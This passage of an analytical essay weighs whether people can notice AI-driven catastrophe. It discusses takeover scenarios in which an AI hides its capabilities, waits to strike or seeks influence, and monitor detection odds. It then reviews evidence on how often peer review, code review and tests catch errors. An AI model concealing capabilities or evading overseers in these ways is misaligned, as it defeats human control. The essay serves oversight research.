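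Yudkowsky also thinks that experience with weaker systems would be a poor guide. An AI may not have a real option of defeating its creators until it is already dangerous, and an AI that expected to be stronger in a month would have a reason to wait. It could also behave in ways that hid how capable it was. If he is right, a long period without suspicious events is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose overseers start out thinking it 50% likely that an AI is preparing a strike, and then notice nothing. If they had ten independent chances to detect the preparations, each with a 20% probability of success, they should now put the probability of a strike being prepared at about 10%. If they may have been unable to detect anything the whole time, as in the right-hand column of the table, they should put it at about 33%.

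The weakest part of this picture is the assumption that the AI would have to do little in the physical world. People developing a new technology usually run many failed experiments, which use materials and laboratory time, and each failure gives someone another chance to ask questions. Yudkowsky answers that a much smarter system would learn from less evidence than people need. Nobody has shown how much less, and the number of visible steps depends largely on that.

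### Losing control slowly

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that people live through for years without agreeing that it is one. AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, which is not quite what people want. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to find the problems and choose the measures too, and they judge that work by further measures.

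Almost every step in this story is public, but the most visible signs look good because prosperity is among the things the systems learn to produce. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but experts disagree in good faith about whether it is. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano doubts that there will be a single moment when most people recognise that things have gone wrong.

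In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. At first they are useful and look harmless. Now and then one fails openly, as when an automated company runs off with its customers' money. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, and Christiano warns that if they handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. The collapse probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, and by the time everyone can see it, it is irreversible.

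Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a similar outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but without any AI system seeking power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems can do the work better, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough to keep institutions serving people. Each decision along the way can be reasonable. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

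Early economic signs could even be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. They also imagine an economy that grows quickly while people's share of economic decisions shrinks, and a state that has less crime and better services but no longer depends on its citizens. But they think people could measure the change, for example by tracking AI's share of national income or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

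*Gradual Disempowerment* locates the danger in the incentives that connect the economy, culture and government, so a reviewer could check each AI system's outputs perfectly, one at a time, and still find nothing to reject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It concludes that much of the response would have to be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

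The slow version gives people the most time, but that may still be only a few years. In an interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that going from AI systems that double people's productivity to systems that make human labour obsolete would take between one and five years. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it takes only a month. Five years is about one term of an elected government, and part of that time would pass before anyone had clear data.

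### An honest mistake on a large scale

The plan to release sterile insects could cause a catastrophe without a hostile AI or a long chain of bad incentives. The system gives its best advice, people follow it, and the advice is wrong. Officials approve the plan, contractors breed the insects and journalists film the release, all in the open. But these steps look exactly as they would if the plan were sound, so nobody can tell from watching them that anything is wrong.

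People get less warning of a mistake if it spreads before the harm shows. Suppose an AI system recommends a new lining for water pipes, wrongly predicting it is safe, and a country's water companies install it in a tenth of their pipes each year. If people begin to fall ill two years after the first installation, doctors can raise the alarm when about a fifth of the pipes have the lining. If the illness takes eight years to appear, about four fifths will have it. Copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the bad advice of human experts tends to stay local because they often disagree.

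One part of *What failure looks like* would also apply to systems with no hidden aims. A local shock pushes a few automated systems into conditions they weren't trained for, and they fail. Their failure makes the shock worse, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Engineers would notice this immediately, but they might not be able to stop it quickly enough.

Visible steps still help most with honest mistakes. A flawed pipe lining doesn't become harder to detect when people look for it, as a hostile AI might. A water company can try the lining in one town and can usually stop installing it once people fall ill. Vermeer also writes that none of the extinction scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. That is some reassurance about extinction, but not about catastrophes short of it.

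### Noticing, understanding and acting

To stop a catastrophe, people have to notice a step, understand that it is dangerous and act before it is too late. Great harm takes many visible actions, but that is evidence only that people will notice something. Suppose, as before, that overseers have an independent 20% chance of noticing each of ten steps. If they understand half of what they notice, and act in time on half of what they understand, they have a 5% chance of stopping the catastrophe at each step. Over ten steps, their chance of stopping it is 40%, compared with an 89% chance of noticing at least one step.

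Understanding an alarm is harder when harmless activity also looks suspicious. If the ten dangerous steps are among 10,000 actions, and the overseers also flag 1% of the harmless ones, they will have about 102 alarms to investigate, of which about two are real. The real alarms may look no worse than the false ones, especially if the AI has arranged for each step to have an innocent explanation.

Overseers can sometimes stop a step without understanding it. A bank can freeze a card after a strange payment without knowing who made it. Similarly, a developer could halt any AI system that tried to extend its own access, and investigate afterwards. This would work well against an early seizure of control, where the dangerous step has a recognisable form, but much less well against a slow loss of control, where the steps are ordinary decisions to buy a better service.

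People can fail to prevent a disaster even when they understand the danger, and in many past disasters they saw the warning signs and dismissed them. Christiano told Filan that people who want to stop relying on AI may have no comparably efficient alternative, so giving it up would require many competitors to agree. He added that once AI systems do most of the work, including running the armed forces, they could prevent people from reversing course. He compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

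*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters here because people who noticed the early effects might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility but argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion. They are less convincing on why this would work everywhere, including in countries where voters had already lost their jobs. But they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, so it would be unwise to rely on noticing alone.

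Defenders of the original claim can fairly reply that people should get more than one chance to learn. The first AI systems that try to seize control may be clumsy, and may fail even if nobody is watching. Suppose five weak systems make an attempt before any strong one does, and overseers have a 50% chance of noticing each attempt. If those chances are independent, overseers will notice at least one attempt 97% of the time, and developers can then change course. If a shared blind spot means that overseers notice either all five attempts or none, the figure stays near 50%. Yudkowsky would add that a system able to judge its own chances would not make an attempt that was likely to fail. The danger is therefore greatest from systems that judge their chances well and smallest from overconfident ones.

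A sceptic can also point out that what counts as suspicious will change. If an AI system rented thousands of processors or began paying a laboratory without permission, somebody would probably investigate. Once companies routinely let AI systems do such things, the same actions will attract much less attention. Developers could deliberately keep some of these actions rare, for instance by requiring a person to approve every purchase of computing power. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, a company that did this alone would lose business to its rivals, so the rule would have to apply to every company.

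## How often peer reviewers find errors in research papers

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, its editor usually sends the manuscript to two or three specialists, who advise whether to accept it, ask for changes or reject it. These reviewers are mostly unpaid, spend perhaps two hours on a paper and see the text but not the underlying data. Since the 1990s, medical journals have measured how well this works by sending reviewers papers with planted errors. Reviewers know roughly as much as the authors, an advantage that overseers of a superhuman AI system would lack.

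### Experiments with planted errors

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues invented a clinical trial in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into the manuscript and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal, and 203 returned a review. On average, the reviewers found about a third of the major errors and a little under a quarter of the minor ones. Just over two thirds missed that the results did not support the paper's conclusions.

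In the same year, Godlee and colleagues (1998) modified a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, so that it had eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Richard Smith, the BMJ's editor at the time, later wrote that about a fifth of the reviewers found none. This average counts all eight weaknesses equally, so it doesn't show whether reviewers noticed the worst ones more often.

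The largest experiment was also at the BMJ. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published trials about the organisation of medical care. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and about 3 in the third. They did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*.

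| | Reviews received | Planted errors | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | about 34% | about 23% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8, counted together | 25% of all errors | |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 29–34% | 17–22% |

Reviewers therefore found major errors roughly one and a half times as often as minor ones. That fits the hope that worse errors are easier to see, but the difference in detection is small compared with the difference in harm. Suppose reviewers miss 70% of major errors and 80% of minor ones, and a missed major error does ten times as much damage. Each major error an author makes would then still do almost nine times as much damage, on average, as a minor one.

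Even this modest advantage may partly reflect how the researchers designed and scored the tests. A reviewer who notices a minor slip may not bother to report it, especially in a paper she wants to reject. Also, before the BMJ trial began, three editors and two epidemiology students read the first paper, and the researchers removed every error that none of the five had found. That was a sensible way to make the test fair, but it excluded the errors most relevant to whether serious flaws can look sound. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of all major errors than the trial found.

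Some major errors were much easier to see than others. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Checking for it is a standard part of judging a trial, and more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper mentioned it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. Researchers who scored 21 rounds of BMJ review of 12 articles similarly found, in preliminary results, that reviewers dealt well with errors inside a study but were much less aware of problems with the assumptions behind it.

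### Rejecting a paper without finding every error

An overseer who only wants to block dangerous work doesn't need to find every flaw in it. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor of primary care, recalled reviewing the BMJ's paper with eight planted errors without knowing it was a test. She told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but they never asked her to. Her score in the experiment would have been at most three out of eight, but an editor who followed her advice would not have published the paper.

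Reviewers recommended rejection much more often than the catch rates alone would suggest. In Baxt's experiment, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions and 15 would have accepted it. About three quarters of the BMJ reviewers who had received no training recommended rejecting the second paper.

However, early stopping doesn't explain all the missed errors. If it did, reviewers who rejected a paper would have reported fewer errors than those who kept reading to help improve it, but they reported more. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance found 17%. At the BMJ, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper had spotted the biased randomisation.

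The high rejection rates also depended on how bad the papers were. Schroter and colleagues remark that BMJ reviewers would not usually receive papers as poor as the ones in their trial. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each of nine major errors, she will notice at least one 96% of the time. If the paper has only one such error, she will miss it 70% of the time. The plan to release sterile insects is sound except for one assumption on page 31, so it resembles the paper with one error.

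### What training, blinding and extra reviewers changed

In the BMJ trial, one group of reviewers attended a day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a third received nothing. On the next paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, against 2.13 for the untrained group. They were also more likely to recommend rejection. Six months later, the groups no longer clearly differed in the number of errors they found, although the reviewers who had studied at home still recommended rejection more often. Over 80% of the reviewers who rated their training had expected it to improve their reviews. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

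Hiding the authors' names did not help Godlee's reviewers find more weaknesses, and neither did asking them to sign their reports. An earlier trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), found that blinded reviews were of slightly higher quality, scoring 3.5 on a five-point scale against 3.1 for the others, but it did not count errors. Adding a statistician as a reviewer was more useful. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled the results of randomised trials, found that this improved the papers.

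Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps mainly with errors that are already fairly visible. Three independent reviewers will all miss an error 12.5% of the time if half of reviewers notice it, and 86% of the time if only one in twenty does. A journal would need about 45 independent reviewers to have a 90% chance of catching the less visible error, and no number would be enough if none of them had learned to look for that kind of error.

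Reviewers also look less hard at results they like. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of the same trial, which differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version and gave its identical methods higher marks. Training an AI system for approval would favour results that reviewers check less carefully.

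### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers can seldom calculate what share of genuine errors reviewers catch. A partial exception is a published medical article in which researchers had identified 39 discrepancies, such as sums that did not add up. One table gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the total. The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the article's tables and figures. The participants missed 95% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. Spending longer on the task helped a little.

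Published corrections show that some serious errors get past peer reviewers. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles on clinical trials and found that 24 had at least one published correction. Of the 38 errors corrected, 6 were major, 20 minor and 12 trivial. One major error was printing a table of "severe" side effects instead of the table of "serious" ones. In drug trials, a severe reaction is an intense one, while a serious reaction is one that, for example, kills the patient or puts her in hospital. A bad headache can be severe without being serious, so the wrong table could make a drug look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a reader who doesn't have the right table might not notice the mistake.

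Errors in mathematics ought to be relatively easy to find, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any flat map if countries that share a border must differ. He imagined removing one country, colouring the rest of the map and putting the country back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he swapped two colours throughout a connected patch of the map, which freed a colour for the missing country. When the country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Each swap was valid by itself, but the first could change the patch that the second relied on, leaving two neighbouring countries the same colour.

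Mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years, until Percy Heawood, a mathematician at Durham, published a map in 1890 on which Kempe's method fails. Anyone can follow the counterexample with coloured pencils, so the error was easy to confirm once somebody had found it. The error was also harmless, because the theorem turned out to be true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer and a development of Kempe's own method.

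The Surgisphere papers of 2020 were discredited much faster. Surgisphere was a small American company that claimed to hold patient records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published a paper based on about 96,000 of these records, which linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among people with Covid-19. Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial. Outside researchers soon published an open letter questioning the data, and journalists at The Guardian found that the paper reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data, and The Lancet retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it.

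The journal's reviewers could have compared the Australian deaths with public figures, but they could not have established from the manuscript whether the records existed. Even the co-authors outside the company had not seen the raw data. The New England Journal of Medicine had published another paper based on Surgisphere data three weeks before the Lancet paper appeared. That paper drew much less attention, and the journal retracted it only after the Lancet paper had brought the company under scrutiny. People look harder at work that has large effects, so a serious error may not last long once it starts to matter, even if reviewers miss it. In this case, though, the scrutiny came after the trial had paused.

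A more recent example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people examined the flagged problems, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says this update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

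According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the set. The site says the main collection was completed in February 2025 and the hardest problems in June 2025, so many of the errors had stood for about a year or longer. The share of errors that the original vetting missed is unknown, because nobody has reported how many it caught. But the 42% figure shows that a large share of the problems in a set can be wrong even after experts have checked them.

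These errors produced no obvious symptom. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, an AI system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, just as if it had failed. Everyone expected failures because the problems were meant to be extremely hard. A system's disagreement with the official answer becomes a reason to doubt that answer only once the system is known to be good at such mathematics.

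### When correction after publication is enough

Defenders of peer review can fairly say that nobody designed it to catch every error. Greenhalgh complained that the BMJ treated review as a technical search for errors, when much of its value lies in interpretation and judgement. Reviewers filter and improve papers, and after publication more scientists test the important results over a longer period by using them. On this view, that later checking makes low catch rates tolerable.

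That longer check works well when other people use a result soon, have what they need to test it and can undo what they did because of it. Heawood had Kempe's whole argument to check. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential analysis of government debt in 2010, but the errors in their spreadsheet became public only in 2013, after a student obtained the file. Surgisphere's critics never saw the data, so they had to argue from implausible totals.

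Even when someone finds an error, other people may not hear about it. Houghton cites a survey in which 59% of cancer doctors had noticed errors in publications but only 13% had reported one, and a third did not read published corrections. He also describes the 1998 Lancet paper that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which the journal retracted in 2010. By the time Houghton wrote, other papers had cited it 820 times since the retraction, compared with 643 times before, though some of them cited it to refute it.

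The delay before the retraction did more damage than the citations. In England, the share of children given the vaccine by age two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Large studies had contradicted the supposed link years before the retraction, so science had corrected itself among specialists. But parents were still refusing the vaccine, and a later correction could not protect children who had already caught measles.

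Correcting errors after a result is used helps least when the first real test of the result is the event it was supposed to prevent. A paper that wrongly concludes that a bridge design can survive an earthquake may go unchallenged until one happens. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research into whether a powerful AI system is safe to release could have the same problem. Scientists can still criticise the argument and repeat the experiments before the release, but they would be doing the same kind of work as the reviewers who missed most of the planted errors, though with more time and people.

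## How often code review and testing catch severe software defects

People can check software by running it, which they can't do with a medical paper. They also keep records of faults that turn up later, so they can sometimes compare what a check found with what it missed.

Three kinds of check for software defects are common. In an inspection, a small team meets to go through a program or its design piece by piece, under fixed rules. In modern code review, a programmer proposes a change, often called a pull request, and a colleague reads it when convenient, then approves it or asks for corrections. In testing, people run the software with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a test can reveal only the faults that its inputs trigger.

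### How many defects each check removes

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out IBM's rules for inspections. A team normally had four members: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Beforehand, they studied the material and a list of the most common errors from recent inspections. At the meeting, one of them explained the program in his own words, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. They classed each error as major or minor but left the repair for later. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that.

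Programmers at Aetna, an American insurer, inspected a program of 4,439 statements this way. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and early testing found another 8 per thousand. The final tests and the first six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of all known errors. About half of the errors caught by inspection were logic errors, mostly logic the programmers had left out rather than written incorrectly.

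The 82% figure counts every error equally and excludes any that nobody had encountered after six months. If another 10 errors per thousand statements appeared only under rare conditions, the true catch rate would be 68%.

Capers Jones, an American consultant who collected figures from many software projects, estimated that formal inspections removed about 65% of the defects present on average, while most single forms of testing removed only 30 to 35%. He estimated that all the checks on a typical American project together removed about 85% before release. Much of his data came from private clients, so other researchers can't easily verify it. The combined figure is at least plausible, because six checks that each removed 30% of the remaining defects would together remove 88% if they didn't tend to miss the same ones. One controlled comparison found that techniques such as testing and code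 reading tended to catch largely different types of error.

### What reviewers comment on

Modern code review is quicker and less thorough than formal inspection, and much of it concerns matters other than serious faults. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius reported in 2009 that about three quarters of the defects found in the reviews they studied affected how easily people could understand or change the code, not what the program did. In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird reported that people at Microsoft said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. But only about one in seven of the review comments in the study was about a defect, and those were mostly small logic errors.

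Comments on security are even rarer. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite a finding that about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* traced the history of 71 security issues that Chromium's reviewers had missed and 114 that the project had registered.

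None of these figures measures the share of serious faults that get caught. Reviewers might write few comments about serious faults because the code contains few of them, especially if its author has already tested it.

### Experiments with known security flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do harm. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three familiar types, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the reviewers may have differed partly in how willing they were to report a suspicion.

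Braz and colleagues tested whether reviewers notice a vulnerability when nobody has told them to look for one. They asked 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code came in two versions, each with one vulnerability caused by failing to check what users entered. The first version allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a field meant for other data, such as a staff number, and the program runs it. The second accepted negative amounts, which a user could exploit. Of the 80 people who received the first version, 65% found the vulnerability, compared with 21% of the 66 who received the second.

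The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. About half of those who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked amount did. Eight people who missed the unchecked amount said they had mistaken an ordinary planted bug for the vulnerability.

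In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a website. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group received no instruction about security. The others were told to look for vulnerabilities, and some also received a checklist.

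| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked amount | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in a log file | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%) |

In the first two rows, the right-hand column also counts people who found the flaw on their second look. The last two rows compare separate groups.

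The only person who noticed the logged password unprompted worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about sensitive information in logs. Others said they had focused on the code's structure or had assumed that somebody else would check its security. Telling reviewers to think about security corrected much of this. The checklists made no significant further difference, even when the researchers cut them to seven items that all applied to the code.

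These results are encouraging for errors that reviewers already know how to recognise, because a single sentence of instruction greatly raised the catch rate. But whoever writes the instruction has to know what kind of error to mention, so an overseer can't direct reviewers to a kind that nobody has encountered yet. She can tell them to look for security flaws because people have been attacking computers for decades.

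### Whether severe flaws were easier to find

Reviewers found the SQL injection three times as often as the unchecked amount. Braz and colleagues designed the comparison to test familiarity. They chose SQL injection because textbooks describe it and the unchecked amount because it lacks a standard form of attack. Most reviewers who found the SQL injection said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. SQL injection is also usually the more dangerous flaw, since it can expose a whole database, but the difference in familiarity makes the result weak evidence that severe errors are easier to see.

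Severity and familiarity are related, though. SQL injection appears in textbooks partly because it has done so much damage. Reviewers learn to recognise severe flaws from earlier disasters, which doesn't prepare them for a severe flaw of a new kind.

The code in the same experiment also had an ordinary bug, an unusual but legitimate case that it handled wrongly. Programmers routinely check for such corner cases. Of the 66 people who read the code with the unchecked amount, 37 found the corner case and 14 found the vulnerability. If the vulnerability was the more serious fault, these people were much more likely to find the milder one. Of the 80 who read the code that allowed SQL injection, more found the vulnerability (52) than the corner case (39).

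Records from real software don't clearly show that severe flaws are easier to catch, either. In 2016 Kees Cook, a Linux security developer, estimated how long known vulnerabilities had existed in the kernel, the core of the operating system, before someone fixed them. The 34 rated high in severity had lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years for those rated medium and 5.0 years for those rated low. The two rated critical, the top rating, averaged 3.3 years, but two vulnerabilities are too few to support a conclusion.

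These averages leave out the flaws that reviewers caught before release and the ones that nobody has found yet. Reviewers could therefore have caught most of the severe flaws, even though the ones they missed took years to find. The records do suggest that severe vulnerabilities that pass review aren't found much sooner than less severe ones.

A larger study by Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues in 2022 estimated that vulnerabilities in open-source projects last about four years on average, from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so an old flaw is about as likely to be found in the coming year as a new one. With an average lifetime of four years, that chance would be about 22% a year, and about 8% of flaws would last more than ten years.

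An optimist can fairly object that vulnerabilities are an unusually hard test of review and testing. The software works perfectly for honest users, and the harm begins only when someone does something its developers did not expect. Severe faults that disrupt normal use are easier to catch. For example, the first person to run a payroll program that pays nobody will notice. Faults like that rarely get into databases or experiments because people fix them the same day.

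### Heartbleed

The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt their traffic with visitors. In 2012 OpenSSL's developers released a version with a small new feature called a heartbeat. One computer sends another a short message, and the other returns the same text to show that the connection is still open. The sender also states how long the text is.

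In plain words, the part of the program that answered these messages did the following:

1. Read what type of message has arrived.
2. Read the length that the sender has stated for the text.
3. Note where in the computer's memory the text begins.
4. Set aside enough memory for a reply of the stated length.
5. Label the reply and write the stated length into it.
6. Starting at the place noted in step 3, copy as many characters as the stated length into the reply.
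7. Add some padding and send the reply.

Each step does what its author intended, and a sender who states the true length gets the right answer. But the program never checks the stated length against the length of the text that arrived. An attacker could send one character and claim to have sent about 65,000. The program would then copy that character and whatever lay next to it in memory, which might include other people's passwords or the secret key that protected the site.

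One of OpenSSL's developers had reviewed the code before accepting it. The error is a missing step, so reading the seven steps in order is a poor way to find it. Most of the logic errors that the inspectors at Aetna found were also omissions. The program failed to check a number that an outsider had supplied, which is the same kind of mistake as the unchecked amount that one reviewer in five noticed. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the error either, because a programmer who hasn't considered that a sender might lie about the length is unlikely to test for it.

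Heartbleed attacks were almost as hard to detect, because the server kept running normally and its usual logs didn't record them. Researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, discovered the flaw independently, and OpenSSL announced it in April 2014, about two years after the release. By then it affected roughly half a million websites. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that somebody had used it to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers. The repair was a few lines of code that compared the two lengths and discarded any message in which they didn't match.

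Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, which is short for OpenSSL if its vulnerabilities really last about seven years on average. Hardly anyone was reading this part of the code, even though people sometimes say open-source code is safe because anyone can read it. A small team maintained the library, and most of the companies that depended on it assumed that others had checked it. Heartbleed is therefore better evidence that vital software may get little scrutiny than that careful searches miss serious flaws. AI systems have since begun to find old flaws that people had overlooked, which makes thorough searches easier.

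### When the tests are wrong

Tests are programs too, and the people who write them make mistakes. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems for measuring how well AI systems write software. Each problem gives the AI system a real fault report from a public software project. The system has to repair the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Three experts judged each problem independently.

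OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious defects in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

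The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the researchers selected because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, which is still a lot given that three experts had approved each problem. As with the FrontierMath problems, a wrong test looked like a failure by the AI system.

These tests rejected correct code, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous. Tests that accept bad code are more dangerous, but the audit was unlikely to find them because it examined problems that a model kept failing. OpenAI did find another way that passing a test can mislead. One of its later models solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the model's reasoning included details recalled from the public release notes for the real repair, including the name of a setting that the tests required.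 All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or descriptions from memory. A pass on such a problem therefore didn't show that the model could have solved a similar problem it had never seen.

### Reviewing code when AI writes most of it

These catch rates apply only when someone checks the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a medium-sized software company that adopted AI tools enthusiastically. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

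Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before. The share they commented on fell by almost half, but the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number that no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold, and the number without any written comment from a person rose about fourfold.

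Closing this gap with careful inspection would be hard. In April 2026 the average active developer produced about 44 pull requests a month, and the median pull request changed 61 lines. At the speeds Fagan recorded, a team of four would need 20 to 72 hours of working time a month to inspect one developer's code, depending on the type of software and not counting preparation. The true figure is probably higher, because a few very large changes would raise the mean size of a pull request well above 61 lines.

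He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in the quality of the company's software. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature for the same part of the code. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get through review. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, serious incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

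That evidence is reassuring about blatant failures, because programmers would have undone within days any code that crashed or gave absurd results. It is much weaker evidence about latent flaws. Nobody undid the change that introduced Heartbleed for about two years, so it would have counted as a success by these measures. When the study ended, the company had relied heavily on AI-written code for less than a year, while the average vulnerability lasts four years.

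He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, so that people can concentrate on the rest. This would save a lot of attention if reviewers could tell from a short description which changes might do serious harm. Some are easy to identify, such as changes to how a program stores passwords or moves money. Heartbleed would have been harder to pick out, because it was introduced with a minor feature that most websites didn't need.

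## Experiments on people checking AI work

He and his colleagues could not count the defects that the company's reviewers missed. Laboratory experiments make this possible because the researchers know in advance what the AI system got wrong.

### Silent and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each did six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed. In the other two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment pointing to the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

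One task was to work out each member's bill at what seems to be a gym. The program had to add up approved charges, leave out cancelled ones and subtract refunds. The silent version ignored refunds, so a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would have a total of $40 instead of zero. The visible version returned an empty result even when there were charges to add up.

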